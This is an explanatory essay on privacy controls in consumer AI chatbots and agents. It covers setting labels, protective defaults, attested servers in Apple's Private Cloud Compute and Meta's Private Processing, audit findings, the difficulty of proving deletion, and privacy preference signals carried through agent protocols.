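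One proposal is to describe what a control does for the user first and put the technical explanation one click away. Others are to show people what changes, such as which data exists before and after a deletion, and to have companies admit what a control can't do. Regulators could also require tests with ordinary users, which seems especially useful because a company could find out cheaply whether people understand its label.

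### Short labels can be wrong

Standard privacy labels could make products easier to compare. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2009 proposal for a "nutrition label" for privacy. Apple and Google now show short privacy labels in their app stores, based on what developers report about their own apps.

A company that writes its own label can repeat the errors in its privacy policy. Jazlan and colleagues found three chatbots sending conversations to Microsoft Clarity, which their privacy policies didn't mention. A label based on those policies would have omitted Clarity too, and readers might have trusted a neat list of recipients more than a vague paragraph. Someone still has to compare the label with what the product does.

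### Objections to saying more

Applying seven rules to every switch could fill a settings page with text nobody reads. Christakis anticipates this and asks for a few stable categories instead of many separate controls. The rewritten label replaces several help pages for most users, but it is more than three times as long as the original, and ChatGPT has many switches. Companies would have to reserve the longer labels for settings that people often misread.

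Precise wording can also be false. "We erase deleted chats within 30 days" was wrong for most ChatGPT accounts during the 2025 court order. A company can write "normally within 30 days" and post a notice when an exception begins. It can't list every future exception, and users may take a short list to be complete, so it should state that any list is incomplete.

Companies that look for abuse have a stronger objection. If OpenAI told every user when a filter had flagged a chat, someone seeking help with a weapon could rephrase the request until the notices stopped. Christakis allows for this by asking for notices only where feasible. A company could delay them, or tell users only that a person had read a chat, without explaining why. Neither risk justifies hiding the general rule, because knowing that a filter exists does little to help people evade it.

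The same objection applies to Sealed Mode, which people might use for abusive or illegal requests. Christakis would limit it to health questions and keep automated checks for emergencies and some kinds of abuse, with human review in exceptional cases. Limiting the subject may be difficult, because a question about a lethal dose can come from a nurse, a novelist or a person in danger, and the person in danger may most need human review.

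Legal duties require less secrecy than companies sometimes suggest. A court may bar a company from telling a particular person about a demand for her data, but the company can still explain beside the delete button that courts sometimes require it to keep chats.

### Would better defaults do more?

Many people will never read a setting's label, however good it is. Among participants whom Kwesi and colleagues showed a training opt-out, 14% had used one in emotional conversations. The figure for deleting a conversation was 46%. If training were off by default, users wouldn't have to find the setting to keep their conversations from being used.

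A default should also partly reflect what people want. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, in which 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health-related information and fewer than 29% accepted training. Those answers fit poorly with products that train on chats unless users opt out. But most of Malki and colleagues' participants had little or no concern about training, so many people who leave it on might not object.

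If training were off by default, companies would lose training data and perhaps some improvements that depend on it. But a company can still sell a chatbot without that data. Anthropic sold Claude to consumers until September 2025 without training on their ordinary chats. A company could also ask each new user to choose, with two equal buttons and neither selected. It would lose less data than with an "off" default, and anyone who read the question would have a real choice.

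For training and personalized ads, a protective default would probably protect users more than better wording, since they lose little by starting with these settings off. The case for such a default is weaker for chat history and memory, because many people want to return to old conversations and couldn't recover them if they were erased by default. Wording matters more for those settings. A protective training default also wouldn't have stopped Grok Build's uploads, because a separate default controlled sending, and users had no visible switch for it.

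## Settings that outsiders can verify

Even when a setting is clearly worded and protective by default, users rely on the company to make it work as described. Several designs let outsiders partly check whether it does, but none covers every stage the data passes through.

| Design | What an outsider can check | What users still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published list of destinations, with a local log | Sending | Everything after the data arrives |
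| Open client code with reproducible builds | Sending | Everything after the data arrives |
| Attested server | Storage, human review and training, as far as the server's software controls them | The chip maker, and anything the check leaves out |
| Destroyed encryption keys | Deletion, if the outsider can also check how the server handles the keys | That nobody kept another copy |
| Third-party audit | Any stage the auditor examines | The auditor, and everything outside the scope and dates |
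| Preference signal | That the user's choice went out with the data | Whether each recipient obeys it |

### On the user's own machine

Based on the ZCode case, 虎嗅网 proposes that companies publish a list of the places their agent sends data, and that the agent keep a log on the user's computer that the user can read.

The list for a coding agent might show that prompts and opened files go to one address, crash reports go to another, and nothing else leaves the user's machine. Anyone who captured the traffic could compare it with the list, and an undeclared storage server would clearly contradict the company's own statement. A log would help people who can't capture traffic. With Grok Build, a log entry for a 5 GB upload of files the agent had never opened would have been easy to notice.

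A log can also show what is in encrypted archives like ZCode's, which a traffic capture can't, because the program can list the files before it encrypts them. But the company's own software writes the log and could leave things out, so someone still has to compare it with the traffic occasionally.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes reports on WhatsApp's AI features that users can export from the app. The reports include the messages the app sent for processing, the answers, the times, and details that identify the server's software. The reports are off by default, so a user who turns them on after becoming suspicious may have no record of earlier requests.

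Open client code lets people look for upload functions and see which settings the program checks. However, the company could have built the program that users install from different code. With a reproducible build, anyone can rule this out by compiling the published code and checking that the result is identical to the file the company distributes. Someone also has to read the code, which takes a lot of work. Willison counted 844,530 lines in Grok Build's released code and 950,933 in Codex.

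Even a perfect review of the client reveals nothing about storage on the server, because the client's code would be the same whether the server erased the tenant's letter after a second or kept it for ten years.

### Checking a server before sending anything

Apple and Meta have each built a system that lets a phone check the server's software before sending it data. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the device. Meta's Private Processing runs WhatsApp's AI features and Incognito Chat, the private mode that Meta announced in May 2026.

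Meta's system processes messages in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server that the machine's other software and its administrators are not supposed to be able to read. The phone's check of that environment is known as remote attestation. If the tenant pasted her landlord's letter into Incognito Chat, it would go roughly like this:

1. AMD, which makes the processor, has built a secret into each chip. The chip uses it to create a signing key, and AMD's certificate confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
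2. When the sealed environment starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded into it. Any change to that software changes the fingerprint.
3. The phone sends a random number. The environment creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the chip signs a report that ties the fingerprint to the new public key and the random number.
4. The phone checks the signature, the chip's security updates and the random number, which shows that the report is new. It also checks that Cloudflare, an outside company, has recorded this software in a log.
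5. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the letter so that only this environment can read it. Otherwise the phone sends nothing.

The log makes it harder for Meta to run a secret version of the software, because the phone would reject any version that Cloudflare had not recorded. Another company, Fastly, relays the first messages and hides the phone's internet address, so Meta can't easily steer one person to a server it has tampered with.

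Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. Somebody has to examine the software and confirm that it can't store the letter or show it to staff. Meta offers its programs to eligible researchers but keeps its models and system prompts private. Cloudflare's log also lacks a Merkle tree, a data structure that would let outsiders detect changes to old entries, so they have to trust Cloudflare not to make any.

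Some data can still leave the sealed environment. If the model needs current information, it can send Meta up to five search queries, each up to 100 characters long and in readable form, which Meta passes to a search engine. Meta says it doesn't attach the user's identity, but a query could contain the landlord's name. Users can see the queries and turn web search off. For a tenant who thought "incognito" also covered searches, this is a wrong-stage gap, because the mode protects storage better than sharing.

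Apple's users have less control over whether their text leaves the device. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that Macs proofread text on the device but sent it to Apple's servers to be summarized. The system selected where to process the text in the background, and the researchers found no setting to use only the local models. Apple's protection also ends if the user chooses to send a request to ChatGPT, as Axios notes in *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*.

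### What inspectors found

Two security companies audited Meta's system in 2025. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, from 12 weeks of work. NCC Group reported 21 issues, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

Several of the serious problems came from things the fingerprint didn't cover. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded a configuration file after the chip had taken the fingerprint. A dishonest Meta employee could have used that file to load code that copied every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the server.

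The original design also had no random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one sealed environment and stole its keys could have reused its old report on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed both problems before launch. Of the 28 issues, it resolved 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unresolved.

These audits came before Incognito Chat, and NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers message summaries. They are good evidence about the underlying design but weaker evidence about anything Meta has added since.

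In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon reported that 30 of the 40 sections it examined in Cloudflare's log were still at their first entry number and the other 10 had never been started, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Meta's current description, in which the number rises with every signature and some software changes weekly. The finding raises doubts about whether outsiders could use the log to check if Meta could read anyone's chats, but it doesn't show that Meta could.

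Apple's system had a gap similar to the one in Meta's configuration file. Drinor, a researcher at Sentry Security, found that a specially made archive could leave files on a server during startup. Apple's attestation did not measure these files, so an altered server could appear unaltered. One such file redirected the server's internal logs to an outside address. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that the logs revealed which app had made a request and how long the prompt was, but doesn't list the prompt's text among the exposed data.

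Drinor tested this only in Apple's research environment, not on the live service. Apple paid a $150,000 reward. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record, says that an attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network and that Apple has fixed the flaw.

Dittmar and colleagues examined the anonymous tokens that let Apple limit use of the service without learning who is asking. Apple describes some of these as one-time tokens, but the researchers could use a single token two to five times. The servers also accepted a mixture of tokens from two Macs, although Apple says in its documentation that they check whether the tokens belong together.

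More surprisingly, Apple's published server code checks a signature that the live servers apparently ignored. A company can therefore publish code for a safeguard that it hasn't turned on. These faults mostly affect access to the service, and none shows that Apple stored a request. The researchers found them because Apple had published enough to compare with the live service. Anyone examining the servers behind an ordinary ChatGPT conversation has much less information to work with.

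Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) noted that Apple effectively owns the signing keys behind its attestation, which limits what the check can guarantee to users. In principle, Apple could vouch for a server it had altered. Meta would need help from its chip suppliers to do the same, a possibility its paper treats as out of scope.

Apple is now extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers with NVIDIA hardware, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. InfoQ (2026) reported that the extension was still a preview in the summer and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. Findings about Apple's own servers may not apply to the extension.

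### Why deletion is hard to prove

A company can prove that it has a file by producing it, but it has no similar way to prove that no copy exists. Dittmar and colleagues point out that cryptography alone can't ensure that a server deletes a request after processing it, so the server's software has to do that.

Attestation avoids part of this problem by letting researchers check that the software never makes a lasting copy. The part of Meta's system that receives requests has no database, and the part that runs the model keeps no cache after a request ends. In a longer conversation, the phone resends the earlier messages with each request. This resembles zero data retention on OpenAI's API, except that outsiders can check the software instead of relying only on a contract.

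When a company needs to store data, it can encrypt the data and later destroy the key. This makes every copy unreadable, including any in a forgotten backup, and is much easier than finding each copy of a large file.

Z.ai could have made the ZCode archives permanently unreadable by destroying its private key, but an outside developer could not have confirmed that it had done so. Users would still have had to trust that nobody had copied the key or kept a decrypted version.

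Meta's system offers better evidence because the session keys exist only on the phone and inside the sealed environment, and attestation covers the software that handles them. Once both sides discard the keys, anyone who recorded the encrypted traffic could not read it.

An auditor can inspect things that neither a phone nor a researcher can check. EY (2026) examined how Apple prepares and certifies servers for Private Cloud Compute, and concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 through April 2026. Those controls include checks that a server arrived unchanged from when it left the factory, which an iPhone owner cannot observe.

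However, EY gave no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services and did not examine physical security at three outside data-center companies. Most iPhone owners can read the report only if they agree not to rely on it.

An auditor could test a delete button more directly by planting canaries (unique marker data) in a hundred test accounts, deleting them, waiting until the retention period had passed, and searching the live systems and backups. Repeating this test without warning would be more convincing than inspecting a storage location after a scandal, as Z.ai's auditors did. It still couldn't rule out a copy in a system the company hadn't mentioned.

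### Signals that travel with the data

A preference signal carries a user's choice to other companies automatically, so she doesn't have to find a setting on each website. The idea is more than twenty years old. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, let websites describe their data practices in a form that browsers could read, but nobody enforced it and few sites adopted it. Do Not Track later let users send sites a request through their browsers not to be tracked, but it also failed because sites could ignore the request.

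Global Privacy Control is technically just as simple: the browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request it sends. But California law gives people a right to opt out of the sale and sharing of their data through this signal, and from 2027 every browser will have to include it. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement actions against companies over it. Kochar and colleagues say compliance is improving steadily but slowly. The right covers sale and sharing, so the signal doesn't by itself stop a chatbot company from training on chats.

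Agents make such a signal harder to deliver. A browser contacts each website itself and can attach the signal every time, while an agent may hand a task to a second agent that hands part of it to a third. Two common standards for these messages are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. Of the 22 companies in the audit by Kochar and colleagues, 16 used MCP in their own products and five used A2A.

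Neither protocol has a field for privacy preferences, so the researchers put the signal in "meta", a field that both protocols provide for extra information. They built eight prototypes this way, covering tasks such as medical questions, email editing and travel booking.

In one example, a user asked for help planning a five-day trip to Japan. Her main agent passed the request to a search agent, which called a search tool, and another agent wrote the itinerary. Without the signal, the system saved the trip to her profile and logged the interaction. With the signal attached to every message, she got the same itinerary, but the tool server blocked the saving and logging and stopped the system from reading her earlier history.

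In another prototype, an agent researches the iPhone 17 across eight technology publishers. Normally all eight publishers and the AI provider log every call. With the signal on, the publishers that honored it stopped logging, but the provider's log was "basically unchanged". It still recorded which publishers the agent had called, in what order and with what questions. This was because the signal went to the publishers, while every call passed through the provider's software. A user could therefore limit what the eight publishers keep without reducing the provider's log, which is the fullest record.

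The prototypes show that agents can pass on a preference without making the answers worse, at least for these tasks, but the researchers built the demonstrations themselves, so they aren't evidence that companies would obey the preference. A "meta" entry has no effect on a program that doesn't look for it. Some of the protection was partial even in the prototypes. In a web-search example, the software still inferred sensitive facts about the user from her searches, such as her health and housing situation, but then didn't save them.

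Whether anyone can check that an opt-out was followed also depends on where the agent runs. If it runs on the user's computer, she can inspect the machine to see whether it kept the session. If a cloud agent buys something overnight, she has to trust the company's claim that the data is gone. Kochar and colleagues note that the opt-out is identical in both cases. Combining the opt-out signal with an attested server might narrow that difference, because researchers could check whether the server's software follows the signal, but the prototypes did not test this.

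### Cost, abuse and the lack of a duty

Sealed servers are expensive to build and inspect. NCC Group's audit took 115 person-days, CyberInsider reports, and each major change adds more to review. Engineers also lose some of their usual tools. At Meta, they can't log in to a sealed production environment to investigate a fault, and only approved types of log message may leave it. Hardware may become less of an obstacle, as a new Google service described by InfoQ offers confidential computing on cheaper graphics processors than before.

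Privacy of this kind can also make a product less personal, because the company doesn't keep a history of the user. Axios mentions this limit for Apple. A phone could store the history instead and send the relevant parts with each request, much as WhatsApp resends a conversation. That would work better for someone with one phone than for someone who uses several devices.

Abuse monitoring is a stronger objection. Meta's system can run automated checks inside the sealed environment, but it is designed so that employees can't see the results. Apple can limit how many tokens a device gets and block its credential, though it isn't supposed to know whose device it is. Either company could therefore refuse a dangerous request or slow down heavy misuse, but would find it hard to review a month of someone's conversations after a complaint.

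That loss seems acceptable to many people for health questions or a letter from a landlord, but it may be less so for an agent that can run commands on other companies' computers. The objection also doesn't apply to every design in the table. A local log or a list of destinations would barely weaken abuse monitoring, since it would show users where their data went but not what triggers a filter. A reproducible build would reveal more about how the client works, but a company can keep its abuse filters on the server.

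These cheaper measures would have exposed the Grok Build and ZCode uploads much sooner. Cost alone doesn't explain why they are uncommon, because companies also have little reason to adopt them. 虎嗅网 expects pressure to come mainly from business customers' purchasing reviews and from occasional scandals. It adds that a developer who clicks "agree" may be risking code that belongs to an employer or a client, so her consent doesn't mean that they accept the upload.

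Global Privacy Control became more effective when states began to enforce it. Kochar and colleagues say the United States has no comparable legal framework for AI agents, and they want lawmakers and engineers to develop the rules and protocols together. A new field in MCP would be easy to add, but without a duty to obey it, companies could ignore it as many ignored Do Not Track.
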